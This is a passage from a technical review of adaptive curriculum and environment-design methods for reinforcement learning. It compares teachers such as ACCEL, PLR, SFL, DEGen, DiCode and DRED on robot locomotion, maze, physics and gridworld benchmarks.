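Mixed random levels achieve 92% of the best method's lead over uniform randomisation on W01-TEK, 79% on Go1, and slightly more than half on Go2 and Barkour. These shares probably understate the benefit of mixing, because choosing the best of fourteen methods after the test favours lucky ones. But the best methods on Go2 and Barkour, which adapt to the student, beat mixed random levels by 6 and 11 points, and those gaps are too large to ignore.

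On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that did best on the random levels at d = 0.25 did not do best on the held-out terrain. The change was most striking on Barkour, where filtering by learnability did best on the held-out terrain. It solved only 31.1% of the random levels, about half as many as the terrain curriculum, so a developer who tested only on those levels would have rejected it.

### Spot and the limits of the ranking

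Spot is the clearest exception to the pattern. PAIRED with two-way copying did best there, at 23.2%, compared with 17.1% for ACCEL and 11.9% for the terrain curriculum. The lead is large relative to the variation between seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But it would be a poor basis for choosing the method for another robot. The same variant solved 0.2% of random levels on Go2, and the spread of its results on W01-TEK suggests that one of its five runs failed completely.

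Spot's results also make the benchmark less informative. Its students succeeded in about 61% of attempts on flat ground, close to the 62% maximum that the turning commands allow, but at d = 0.25 every method's success rate fell to between 14% and 18%. No method could cross gaps, and the steepest uphill slope that any method climbed at least half the time was 5.2°. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the terrain ranges to suit W01-TEK, which may have left Spot with few levels of useful difficulty. But the easy levels did not help Spot either, so excessive difficulty cannot fully explain the poor results.

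The overall ranking also depends on a lenient statistical rule. For each robot and set of test levels, Gilewicz and colleagues form a top group from the best method and every method not significantly worse at the 5% level. They make 260 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. The terrain curriculum is in 13 of the 20 top groups, ACCEL is in 11, and uniform randomisation is in none. A method can also qualify because its results vary widely between runs. On W01-TEK's levels at d = 0.25, the copying variant is in the top group with an average of 70.3%, while easy random levels are excluded with 90.2%, because the copying variant's runs differ so much that its gap from the best method is not significant.

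The main results on Go1 do not depend on this rule. The 27-point gain from easy levels at d = 0.25 and their 7-point deficit against the terrain curriculum on held-out ground are each about 13 times their standard error. Both would remain significant after a strict correction. The order of ACCEL and the terrain curriculum on held-out ground is much less certain, since only 0.7 points separate them.

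The results may not hold with longer training or a different student. On W01-TEK almost every method stopped improving within about 100 million steps, but on Go1 and Barkour success was still rising after a billion. More training could favour methods that reach hard terrain late. The benefit of easy levels may also be specific to students like PPO, which learn little from failed attempts. In the goal-reaching experiments, the ranking of Goal GAN and uniform sampling reversed when the student could reuse its failed attempts.

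### When difficulty has no single scale

BipedalWalker and the quadruped benchmark both use eight parameters, so comparing them cannot show how the results change as parameters are added. In a five-parameter version of BipedalWalker, ACCEL's students succeeded in 65% of attempts on the hard mixture and Robust PLR's in 21%, which suggests that ACCEL's advantage does not require eight parameters. Here too, ACCEL had the benefit of easy starting levels.

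The two level spaces also share an obvious easiest setting, which many tasks lack. In hide-and-seek, an example from Parker-Holder and colleagues, a level that is easy for the agent may need a more complex layout. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) describes a similar problem for robots that must walk at different speeds as well as on different terrain. It is hard to say whether walking slowly up stairs is easier than running fast over gravel, so a designer cannot order the two by difficulty.

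Their teacher selects from a fixed list of tasks by learning progress, the change in a task's average reward R since the previous evaluation. The probability of choosing task i is:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{(R_i^{\text{new}} - R_i^{\text{old}})/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{(R_j^{\text{new}} - R_j^{\text{old}})/\beta}}$$

If β = 2 and the rewards on three tasks rose by 6, 2 and 0, the teacher chooses those tasks about 84%, 11% and 4% of the time. Tasks that the student has mastered and tasks that it always fails both show no progress, so the teacher rarely chooses them.

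On flat ground, target speeds of up to 4 m/s were divided into eight ranges, and this teacher concentrated first on slow walking and then on faster speeds. It beat uniform sampling, PLR and a curriculum that raised the top speed on a fixed schedule. The scheduled curriculum taught slow walking quickly, but the robot got worse at it once the schedule added speeds that were still too hard. Li and colleagues then trained a policy on combinations of speed and terrain, and it drove a real robot at 2.5 m/s over stairs, slopes and gravel.

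That schedule advanced regardless of the student's success, unlike the benchmark's terrain curriculum, so the experiment does not show that learning progress would beat the benchmark's curriculum. Gilewicz and colleagues replaced ACCEL's usual score with learning progress. This is a slightly different method because ACCEL's buffer keeps changing. On Go1 it scored 64.0% at d = 0.25, the best result of all, but only 40.4% on held-out terrain. On Barkour it scored 59.0% and 30.1%, close to the results for easy random levels.

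## Navigation and physics tasks: what happens as the level space grows

A filtering teacher can fail because its random draws contain no useful levels, or because its score doesn't identify the useful levels they do contain. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual regret estimates missed useful levels in robot navigation, even though the random draws contained enough of them.

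### Buffers full of solved levels

Rutherford and colleagues' main simulator, JaxNav, places a wheeled robot on an 11 × 11 metre map with walls covering up to 60% of the area. The robot measures distances to nearby obstacles with a laser scanner and must reach a goal without hitting anything. They took the best student trained with PLR and MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. They compared each level's scores with the student's success rate on that level.

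MaxMC did not correlate with learnability. It rose slightly with the success rate, although a measure of regret should fall as the success rate rises. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the student had already mastered ranked alongside those it was still learning.

The contents of the level buffers, averaged over training, show the effect:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
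|---|---|---|---|
| All random draws | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Chosen by learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The mean success rate was 0.84 and the mean learnability only 0.02, so the student must have solved most levels in the buffer almost every time and the rest almost never. Selecting levels by estimated regret seems to have removed some impossible ones, since success rates were higher in the buffers than on random levels. But learnability was hardly higher in the buffers than on random levels.

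The student's value estimates are probably poor here because the robot sees only its surroundings. To test whether regret itself was the problem, Rutherford and colleagues built a teacher that drew only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, where p is the success rate, which is close to true regret. In JaxNav with one robot, this teacher did as well as one that chose levels by learnability. When the draws included impossible levels, the score worked badly because those levels, with a success rate of 0, ranked highest. Regret therefore worked well as long as the teacher could exclude impossible levels.

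### Sampling for Learnability

Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the filtering method that Rutherford and colleagues propose, scores levels by their measured learnability. By default, the student plays each of 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps without learning from them. For the next 50 updates, half of each training batch of 256 levels comes from the 1,000 highest-scoring levels.

The experiments often departed from these defaults. In JaxNav, the buffer held only 100 levels and supplied the entire batch. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that a small buffer helps because the student practises each level more often. Judging by the table above, useful levels may also be too rare to fill a larger buffer. If learnability averages 0.01 over all draws, at most about 5% of them can score 0.2 or higher, which is 250 levels in 5,000. A buffer of 1,000 would then consist mostly of levels with little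 to learn from.

They tested the method in four domains:

- **JaxNav with one robot.** All methods had similar average success, but SFL did better on the hardest levels.
- **JaxNav with four robots.** SFL clearly beat the other methods, while PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomisation.
- **Minigrid**, with mazes of up to 60 walls. Most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, and SFL led on the hardest random ones.
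- **XLand-Minigrid**, with tasks from a database of 3 million sets of rules. SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation. ACCEL could not take part because it has no way to edit the stored tasks.

Much of the benefit comes from avoiding levels that the student always or never solves. When Rutherford and colleagues gave every other level the same score, the method still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, though by less than with p(1−p). A score that favoured levels with the lowest success rates above zero, as regret would, matched learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

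### Testing on the worst levels

Average success hides most of these differences because every method solves the great majority of random levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore measured each student's success on the levels where it does worst. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, let the student try each one ten times and picked out the worst α%, for various values of α. The student then played those levels again, and only the new attempts counted:

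$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{|W_{\alpha}|}\sum_{\theta \in W_{\alpha}} \hat{p}_{\theta}$$

W_α is the set of worst levels and p̂ is the success rate in the second round. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance.

The second round is necessary because some levels look bad by chance, an error that fresh attempts remove. Suppose the student's true success rate is 50% on all 10,000 levels. In ten attempts at each, it would succeed at most once on about 107 of them, so the worst 1% would appear to have a success rate of about 9%.

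The test suits regret-based teachers better than a handful of hand-drawn mazes would, because these teachers are meant to produce good worst-case performance. But the 10,000 levels come from the same random generator as the training levels, so the test measures little about performance under distribution shift. Each student also has its own set of worst levels, so two students with the same score may fail on different ones.

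### Matching the compute

SFL requires far more simulation than the methods it beat. Scoring 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each takes 10 million steps. In JaxNav with one robot, the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. Domain randomisation needs no scoring, so SFL simulates about 2.5 times as many steps for the same number of updates.

Rutherford and colleagues matched running time, which put SFL at little disadvantage because scoring is fast on a graphics processor. Scoring runs thousands of levels in parallel and requires no updates. In Minigrid, it took only 2.2 of the 37.9 seconds in each cycle, so they gave all methods the same number of updates. In JaxNav with one robot, they gave SFL slightly fewer updates so that it took no longer than ACCEL, and in XLand-Minigrid they matched SFL's running time to PLR's.

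With four robots, however, the comparison matched only the number of updates. On the same type of processor, an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18, so part of SFL's lead there may come from extra compute. Its advantage could also shrink or disappear with a slow simulator or a fixed budget of steps, like the one in the quadruped benchmark.

### The score matters as much as the source

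The quality of the regret estimate can matter more than the choice between filtering and editing. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, filtering and editing teachers both did significantly better when they estimated regret with MaxMC rather than positive value loss. Mead and colleagues found even larger differences in mazes that can contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes of this kind, the student can reach the goal without using either, but the test mazes all require the key.

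They also ran the comparison in Sokoban, a puzzle where the student pushes boxes onto storage squares. The table shows the share of test levels solved with each score, including their own, maximised negative advantage (MNA).

| Score | Key mazes, PLR | Key mazes, ACCEL | Sokoban, PLR | Sokoban, ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 3% | 45% | 13% | 16% |
| MaxMC | 29% | 72% | 36% | 51% |
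| MNA | 84% | 90% | 36% | 21% |

Domain randomisation, which does not choose levels, solved 52% of the key mazes. PLR did worse than that with either of the older scores and far better with the new one. In Sokoban, MNA was no better than MaxMC for PLR and much worse for ACCEL, so no score in this comparison is best everywhere.

SFL solved 68% of the key mazes but only 2% of the Sokoban levels. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. PLR still reached 36% using random draws, so a lack of useful levels cannot fully explain SFL's result. PLR may have done better because its buffer keeps a rare useful level for as long as it scores well, whereas SFL replaces its whole buffer after each new draw.

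*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises SFL for giving no credit to hard levels the student has not yet solved, and trains a classifier to estimate which conditions are feasible. Such a classifier could in principle separate hard levels from impossible ones.

### Building the maze while the student explores it

Rutherford and colleagues themselves expect filtering to become impractical in very large level spaces, where random draws rarely produce valid levels. The share of useful draws can fall exponentially with the number of parameters that matter, as in the earlier calculation for robot goals. A learned generator could avoid this problem, but the learned generators in earlier experiments usually did worse than random draws.

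One reason is that the generator receives its reward only after the maze is finished. If a generator makes 60 choices and the finished maze earns a high reward, training makes all 60 choices more likely, including walls in a corner the student never visited. The effects of these irrelevant choices average out over many mazes, but more choices require more mazes.

Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), the method of Mead and colleagues that builds the maze during play, relies on the student seeing only a 5 × 5 square in front of it. For each new cell, the generator chooses between a wall, an empty cell, the goal, the key and the door. Its reward for a choice is:

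$$r_g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=\tau(g)}^{\tau(g+1)-1} G_t$$

Here τ(g) is the student's step when the generator makes choice g, T is the length of the episode and G_t is the estimated regret at step t. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, and new cells come into view at steps 1, 4 and 8. If G is 0 for the first three steps, 0.5 for the next four and 0.1 for the last three, the generator receives rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.03. A generator that completed the maze in advance would receive only the total, 0.23, after its last choice, with no indication that the cells added at step 4 accounted for most of it.

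A generator that can change a level during play might exploit that ability, as PAIRED's generator did in a robotics task by treating its two agents differently. DEGen avoids that particular failure because it has one student and no antagonist. It also cannot alter cells it has already filled in.

To estimate G over n steps from step t, Mead and colleagues compute:

$$V^{\max}_n(s_t) = \max_{0 \le k \le n}\left(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j} r_{t+j} + \gamma^{k} V(s_{t+k})\right)$$

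$$G_t^{(n)} = V^{\max}_n(s_t) - \left(\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{j} r_{t+j} + \gamma^{n} V(s_{t+n})\right)$$

The first line is the highest return predicted by the student's value estimate at any point along the way, including rewards already collected. In a deterministic environment with accurate value estimates, this prediction cannot exceed the best achievable return, because a policy could repeat the student's actions up to the point with the highest prediction and continue from there. The second line subtracts the prediction after n steps. G_t is a weighted average of these gaps over different values of n, and MNA is the average of G_t over the episode, or zero if the student has never solved the level.

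Both of DEGen's changes were necessary. A generator that used the new score but built the whole maze in advance solved 34% of the ordinary test mazes, compared with 76% for domain randomisation and 96% for DEGen. With either of the older scores, DEGen did no better than domain randomisation. PAIRED performed very poorly in the key mazes, because its generator receives no reward for a maze that requires a key until the antagonist has learned to use one.

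### Results as the mazes grow

Mead and colleagues then trained students in larger mazes while keeping the same test mazes. All three methods in the table use the new score, and each number is an average over eight runs.

| Training mazes | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13, no key | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| 13 × 13, with key | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 × 17, with key | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21, with key | 43% | 31% | 80% |

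In the 17 × 17 mazes, filtering and DEGen performed about equally well. In the 21 × 21 mazes, students trained with DEGen solved nearly twice as many test mazes as those trained with PLR. This is the most direct evidence so far that a learned generator gains an advantage as the level space grows. Students trained for 15,000 updates at these two sizes and 30,000 at 13 × 13, so shorter training may partly explain the drop in performance from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17. It cannot explain PLR's drop from 77% at 17 × 17 to 43% at 21 × 21, because training was equally long at both sizes.

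Mead and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of finding mazes where the key matters. But with their settings, PLR would have tried at least about 1.9 million random mazes in a run, so it probably found some where the key matters. The student also has to solve such a maze before its score can rise above zero. In a larger maze, an untrained student is less likely to find the key, then the door and then the goal by chance. A learned generator can produce more mazes like the first few the student solves, whereas PLR has to wait until random sampling produces another.

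ACCEL's drop is harder to explain this way, since editing also builds on earlier successes. Random edits may not help much in these mazes because a small edit seldom makes a maze slightly harder. Adding a key, for example, does nothing unless a locked door blocks every route to the goal. In Sokoban, an edit can add one box and its storage square, which raises the difficulty gradually. ACCEL with MaxMC solved 51% of the Sokoban levels and DEGen solved 49%, a difference within the variation between runs.

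A DEGen run in the 13 × 13 key mazes took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. Mead and colleagues gave each student the same number of updates, so PLR might have narrowed DEGen's lead if it had trained for four times as long. For small mazes, where the results are close, PLR and ACCEL are the better choice because they are faster.

The method also requires identifying which parts of a level the student is about to see. This is easy in a grid but difficult in a three-dimensional game. The method would not work for a parameter such as gravity, which affects the student from the first step.

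### When the student stops learning

Performance can also fall in a larger level space because the student deteriorates during training. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, studied this in Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics tasks. A random generator assembles each level from shapes, joints and thrusters, and separate hand-designed levels serve as a test. Kinetix comes in three sizes:

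| Size | Shapes | Joints | Thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to 7 | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| Medium | up to 9 | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| Large | up to 16 | up to 6 | up to 2 |

They trained students with PLR for 2 billion steps. The students did worse as the levels got larger. In Large, positive value loss remained high even though the student rarely solved the replayed levels and their learnability was low. PLR therefore kept favouring levels from which the student was not learning. However, the published settings list MaxMC as the replay score, so positive value loss may not be exactly what determined the replays.

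The weights of the student's neural network had also grown, and its internal representations of different situations had become more alike. In Large, its value estimates became worse at distinguishing promising situations from unpromising ones. This also harms the teacher, because PLR calculates its scores from those estimates.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed how the student learns and left the replay rule alone. They made two changes to the value estimate:

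- **Weight clipping** resets any weight that grows beyond a fixed limit back to that limit after each update.
- **A categorical value loss** has the network assign probabilities to 51 ranges of possible returns, instead of predicting a single number. With the usual squared error, a prediction that is off by 10 pushes the output ten times as hard as one that is off by 1. With the categorical loss, the push on each output is never greater than 1.

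Together, the two changes raised solve rates and returns in all three sizes without extra simulation. In Large, weight clipping alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The choice of limit matters, since one four times looser than theirs made results much worse.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from better levels. The replay rule selected different levels once the student had changed, but late in training their learnability in Large was lower than before, and they contained similar numbers of shapes. The same two changes also helped students trained with SFL, ACCEL and domain randomisation. Domain randomisation never adapts to the student, so adaptive teachers cannot be the only cause of the deterioration.

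An experiment measures how well a teacher and a student do together, so a poor result can come from the student rather than the teacher. If the student can no longer learn, even well-chosen levels produce no progress, and a researcher who looks only at the final score may conclude that the teacher chose badly. This cannot fully explain the poor results in the 21 × 21 mazes, because the same kind of student reached 80% with DEGen's levels. Kinetix shows that the same teacher can produce much better results with a student that is better able to learn.

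In Small, the unmodified student's return declined between 2 and 5 billion steps while the stabilised student's kept rising, so a comparison at 2 billion steps would understate the difference between them. Obando-Ceron and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that weight growth causes the decline, and they tested only PPO in Kinetix.

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) reports another remedy for the student, which is to draw on more levels running in parallel for each update. With SFL in Kinetix, performance then kept improving for much longer. The largest runs used over a million parallel levels, 512 times as many as the original Kinetix experiments. The benefit was greatest on the large tasks, while about 65,000 levels seemed to be enough for the small ones.

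The extra processors also let the teacher score more candidate levels. Scoring more levels without larger updates did not stop the stagnation, so finding better levels was not the main obstacle in this case. The two remedies can work together, since Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that stabilising the student helped with as few as 128 parallel levels and with the usual 2,048.

### Levels written as programs

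Another way to search a very large level space is to use a language model with some prior knowledge of the task. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) tries this in Craftax, the survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and descend through increasingly dangerous floors. In its method, DiCode, a language model writes each level as a Python program. The program can place resources and enemies, give the student equipment, change rules such as how much damage enemies do, and set a goal.

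1. The teacher picks a parent level that the student solves at least half the time, favouring high learnability. It skips parents that already have a descendant solved in at least a quarter of attempts.
2. The language model receives a description of the parent and the student's success rates, both on that level and in the ordinary game. It describes a new level and then writes the code.
3. The student plays briefly in the new level to check that the program runs. About 60% of programs pass.
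4. The student trains on a mixture of new levels, stored levels and the ordinary game, which always makes up 20% of the training.

After 2 billion steps, DiCode's students averaged a return of 48.6 on unseen worlds from the ordinary game. The best result without DiCode was 41.6, from a student trained on the ordinary game with no curriculum. DiCode's students made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They defeated two kinds of enemy from the third floor in 15% and 11% of episodes, which no other student managed.

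The experiment doesn't show that a language model is better than filtering in the same level space, because the PLR and SFL teachers could only choose random seeds, which determine the terrain. They couldn't give the agent a sword or weaken an enemy. Monette and colleagues had already noted that a high share of random Craftax levels are useful, which leaves little to gain from choosing among seeds.

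Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out what mattered:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.9 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.4 |
| Model sets only the goal | 42.8 |
| Model knows nothing about the student or the parent level | 41.1 |

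A language model given the rules of the game but no information about the student's progress gave no improvement over ordinary training. Setting goals without changing the world helped only slightly, so most of the benefit depended on adjusting the starting conditions and rules to suit the student. Choosing parents at random kept about 70% of the increase in return, but success against the two third-floor enemies fell below 1%.

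DiCode took about 32 hours per run, compared with 9 for ordinary training, and needed extra processors to run the language model. Nearly half of that time was spent compiling new levels, whereas the other methods compile only once. DiCode's lead would probably be smaller if every method ran for the same amount of time.

The experiment also lacks a control like the one for walking robots, which showed that easy random terrain accounted for much of ACCEL's apparent advantage. For this control, a designer who knows Craftax could write a few dozen levels that start the student on deeper floors with suitable equipment, and let PLR or SFL choose among them. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain requires a language model that keeps writing new levels during training.

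## A gridworld with a target distribution: overfitting against distribution shift

The experiments so far mostly tested for either overfitting or distribution shift, but not both. In the maze experiments, for example, any solvable maze counted as part of the task, so a generator could hardly produce levels outside it. Garcin and colleagues built a gridworld in which both failures can occur, and used it to test data-regularised environment design (DRED), which generates new levels from a model of existing ones.

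### Moss near the goal, lava far from it

The student walks through a 15 × 15 grid and sees only two tiles to each side and four ahead. It earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner, and nothing if it steps on lava or runs out of time. Moss, which is safe to walk on, tends to lie near the goal, and lava far from it. Because the student rarely sees the goal, the best policy is to search areas with a lot of moss and keep away from lava.

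A program builds the walls from small base patterns, then places the goal, the start and the tiles. Garcin and colleagues used four patterns to make 512 training levels and 2,048 held-out levels. They also made two harder test sets that follow the same rule about moss and lava. The 448 edge cases use 14 new patterns and have between a fifth and a half as much moss, and half of them also have two to five times as much lava. The 216 larger levels measure 45 × 45.

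The simulator can also produce solvable levels where the tiles carry no information or mislead the student. Suppose the student often comes to a fork with moss on one side and lava on the other. The moss side leads to the goal 90% of the time in the target levels, but 50% of the time when tiles are placed randomly. If the student follows moss, a teacher that looks for failures will keep the random levels where moss leads away from the goal. Suppose the moss side is correct at only 30% of the forks in these levels, and that they make up four fifths of the training, with target levels making up the rest. The moss side is then correct 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, so the student does better in training by avoiding moss. Checking that every level has a solution would not prevent this.

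### Generating levels from examples

DRED's generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that train together. The encoder turns a level into a probability distribution over codes, which are lists of numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into a level. Training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

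Here x is a level, z a code, q the encoder's distribution and p(x|z) the decoder's. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, with weight β, penalises encoder distributions that differ from a shared bell-shaped one, p(z). This keeps the codes of different levels close enough together that a code between two others usually decodes to a plausible level.

1. The autoencoder trains on the 512 example levels before the student starts.
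2. The teacher puts the 512 levels in a buffer, trains the student on levels from the buffer and scores them by absolute value loss.
3. It picks random pairs of example levels and decodes codes that lie between the two.
4. The student plays the new levels without learning from them. The teacher discards any that the student never solves, and stores the others if they score higher than the worst generated level in the buffer.
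5. Training starts on the example levels alone and moves gradually towards generated ones.

More than 70% of the interpolated levels have a path to the goal. Step 4 removes the rest, along with solvable levels that are still too hard for the student.

The teacher draws training levels from the following mixture:

$$P_{\Lambda} = (1-\rho)\big[(1-\eta)P_S + \eta P_{S'}\big] + \rho P_R$$

Levels are drawn from the 512 examples by score under P_S and by staleness under P_R, and from the whole buffer by score under P_S′. With ρ = 0.3, the share reserved for the examples is 0.3 + 0.7(1 − η). As η rises from 0 to 1 during training, this share falls from 100% to 65% at the midpoint and 30% at the end. Garcin and colleagues introduced the schedule because levels from outside the target distribution did the most harm early in training.

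### Two ways to fail

Every student trained for 27,000 updates. The table shows the percentage of levels solved at the end.

| Teacher | 512 examples | Held-out levels | Edge cases | Larger levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling of the examples | 99 | 77 | 40 | 13 |
| Replay of the examples (PLR) | 100 | 79 | 45 | 10 |
| Domain randomisation | 48 | 49 | 46 | 16 |
| Robust PLR | 28 | 29 | 19 | 2 |
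| ACCEL | 34 | 36 | 31 | 6 |
| DRED | 100 | 95 | 87 | 46 |

The students of the two teachers restricted to the examples overfitted. They solved nearly every training level but failed on more than a fifth of new levels from the same source. Replay hardly improved on uniform sampling here, unlike on Procgen.

Domain randomisation did not overfit. Its success rate was about the same on the examples, the held-out levels and the edge cases. On the held-out levels it was about 30 points behind replay, because the agent did not learn the rule about moss from random levels. Its results also varied so much between runs that its lead over ACCEL and Robust PLR may be due to chance. On the edge cases and the larger levels, domain randomisation did about as well as training on the examples, so real examples were an advantage only on tests that closely resembled them.

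DRED did best on all three tests, but it had advantages over the other methods. It received 512 examples of the target task, while domain randomisation, Robust PLR and ACCEL received none. It also used extra simulation to score its new levels, which the two teachers restricted to those examples did not need. The number of runs is unclear because the results tables list five per method and the description of the setup lists three.

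### A small gap and a low score

The generalisation gap can be small because a student does badly on both the examples and the held-out levels. ACCEL's gap was −0.02, compared with 0.24 for replay and 0.09 for DRED, but its students averaged a return of only 0.27 on the examples and 0.29 on the held-out levels.

ACCEL's shift-induced gap was 0.66, so its students averaged about 0.27 + 0.66 = 0.93 on the levels ACCEL gave them. DRED's students averaged 0.92 on the examples. ACCEL's students had therefore learned to solve levels about as well as DRED's students had, but they had not learned to solve the designer's levels. In the 2023 version of the work, Garcin and colleagues called this over-generalisation.

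The evidence is weaker for Robust PLR. Its students averaged about 0.42 on the levels it served, and the shift gap varied widely between runs. Some students may have learned little of any task, or the teacher may have been serving mostly hard levels when training ended.

Garcin and colleagues also measured the shift in the levels themselves. They recorded how often each type of tile appears at each distance from the goal, and compared the training levels with the examples using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

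$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The result is 0 when the two distributions match. It was 0.11 for DRED, 0.29 for replay, 0.38 for ACCEL, 0.42 for domain randomisation and 0.46 for Robust PLR. Replay used only genuine examples but still shifted the distribution more than DRED did, because it played a few of them far more often than the rest.

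### Which part of DRED matters?

Unlike ACCEL, DRED starts from real levels, continues to train on them and generates new levels with a learned model. Two intermediate versions help separate the effects of these differences. ACCEL-D starts with the 512 examples in its buffer and edits levels at random, but chooses from the whole buffer by score from the beginning. EL-DRED also edits levels at random, but follows DRED's gradual schedule.

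| Version | Held-out levels | Edge cases | Larger levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| ACCEL-D | 57% | 41% | 13% |
| EL-DRED | 89% | 80% | 34% |
| DRED | 95% | 87% | 46% |

The largest improvement on every test comes from the schedule, which Garcin and colleagues describe as the only difference between ACCEL-D and EL-DRED. If so, ACCEL-D still drew 30% of its training levels from the examples through the staleness term, but this was not enough to keep the student on the target task. The effect of starting from real levels is harder to isolate, because ACCEL and ACCEL-D also seem to differ in how they score levels.

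The learned model raised the success rate by 6 points on the held-out levels, 7 on the edge cases and 12 on the larger levels. None of these differences is statistically significant, although a separate analysis of returns found that DRED was more likely than EL-DRED to achieve the higher return. Random edits, which did badly in ACCEL, worked well when the student kept training on real levels. EL-DRED beat replay of the examples by 10 points on the held-out levels and by 35 on the edge cases. A developer who has a few hundred examples but no good generative model could therefore get most of the benefit by gradually mixing in edited levels.

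The experiment does not include students trained on unlimited levels from the true generator, which would show how much performance DRED loses by working from 512 examples. The experiment also does not test a version of domain randomisation that places moss near the goal and lava far from it. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, a similarly simple rule about which objects a task could mention removed most of the adaptive teachers' lead.

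### Beyond one small gridworld

Garcin and colleagues designed the task to expose the conflict between overfitting and distribution shift, so it shows that an ungrounded generator can teach the wrong task, but not how often this happens. They also knew the target distribution and could draw as many examples and test levels from it as they wanted. A developer with 512 examples from a warehouse or a city does not know whether they are representative, and a generator trained on them is likely to omit whatever they omit. The edge cases show that DRED's students can handle new wall patterns and scarcer moss, but those levels still follow the rule that all the examples share.

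Later experiments with robots found a similar ranking of methods. Yu, Xu and Liu (2025), in *ADEPT*, trained a wheeled robot to cross rough ground using a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic samples by removing noise step by step. Their teacher adds noise to existing terrains, blends them and lets the model remove the noise again. More noise leads to less familiar terrain. The weight of terrain e in the blend depends on how close the robot's success rate there, s(e), is to a target rate:

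$$w(e) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s(e)-s_{\text{target}})^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In simulated tests on 30 terrains, the robot reached its destination in 87% of attempts when the teacher generated training terrains from real examples, 67% when the teacher selected from a fixed set of natural terrains, and 43% when the teacher adjusted the parameters of a hand-designed terrain program. The three approaches ranked in the same order in the gridworld. The published averages don't include the spread across training runs, but the differences are large.

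A similar test with a learned generator supports the case for continuing to train on real examples. In *GACL*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a teacher as in PAIRED, but had it choose codes for an autoencoder trained on reference tasks. The student also practised on the reference tasks themselves. In cluttered rooms, a wheeled robot succeeded in 82% of attempts. Success fell to 76% when the student practised only on generated tasks, even though the autoencoder had still been trained on the reference tasks. An earlier paper on the method, *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reports that training on reference tasks alone, with no curriculum, also gave 76%, so combining the two kinds of task worked better than using either alone. For a four-legged robot, leaving out the reference tasks lowered success from 79% to 74%. All of these "real" tasks came from simulators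 whose rules the teacher did not know, so neither result shows that the method works with data from actual buildings or terrain.

The generator can even replace the simulator. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) recorded a million steps from 200 levels in each of seven Procgen games and trained a model to predict what happens next. The student then practised entirely inside this model. In all seven games, it earned higher returns on unseen levels when the starting points and lengths of its practice episodes were chosen by prioritized replay rather than at random. In Jumper, the return was 5.8 instead of 4.1. Selection can therefore still help once a generator is grounded, but the researchers caution that the quality of the imagined episodes depends on the variety in the recordings.

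Driving researchers also ground their generators by restricting what an adversary may do. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) keeps the other vehicles' movements close to a learned model of realistic traffic. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) requires every dangerous situation to have a safe way out, and reports that a policy trained this way drives better than one trained with unconstrained adversarial traffic. The policy still crashed in 15% of ordinary test scenarios. Requiring a safe way out excludes hopeless situations, but it would not have excluded the gridworld's misleading levels, because those can all be solvable.

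### Correcting for a known shift

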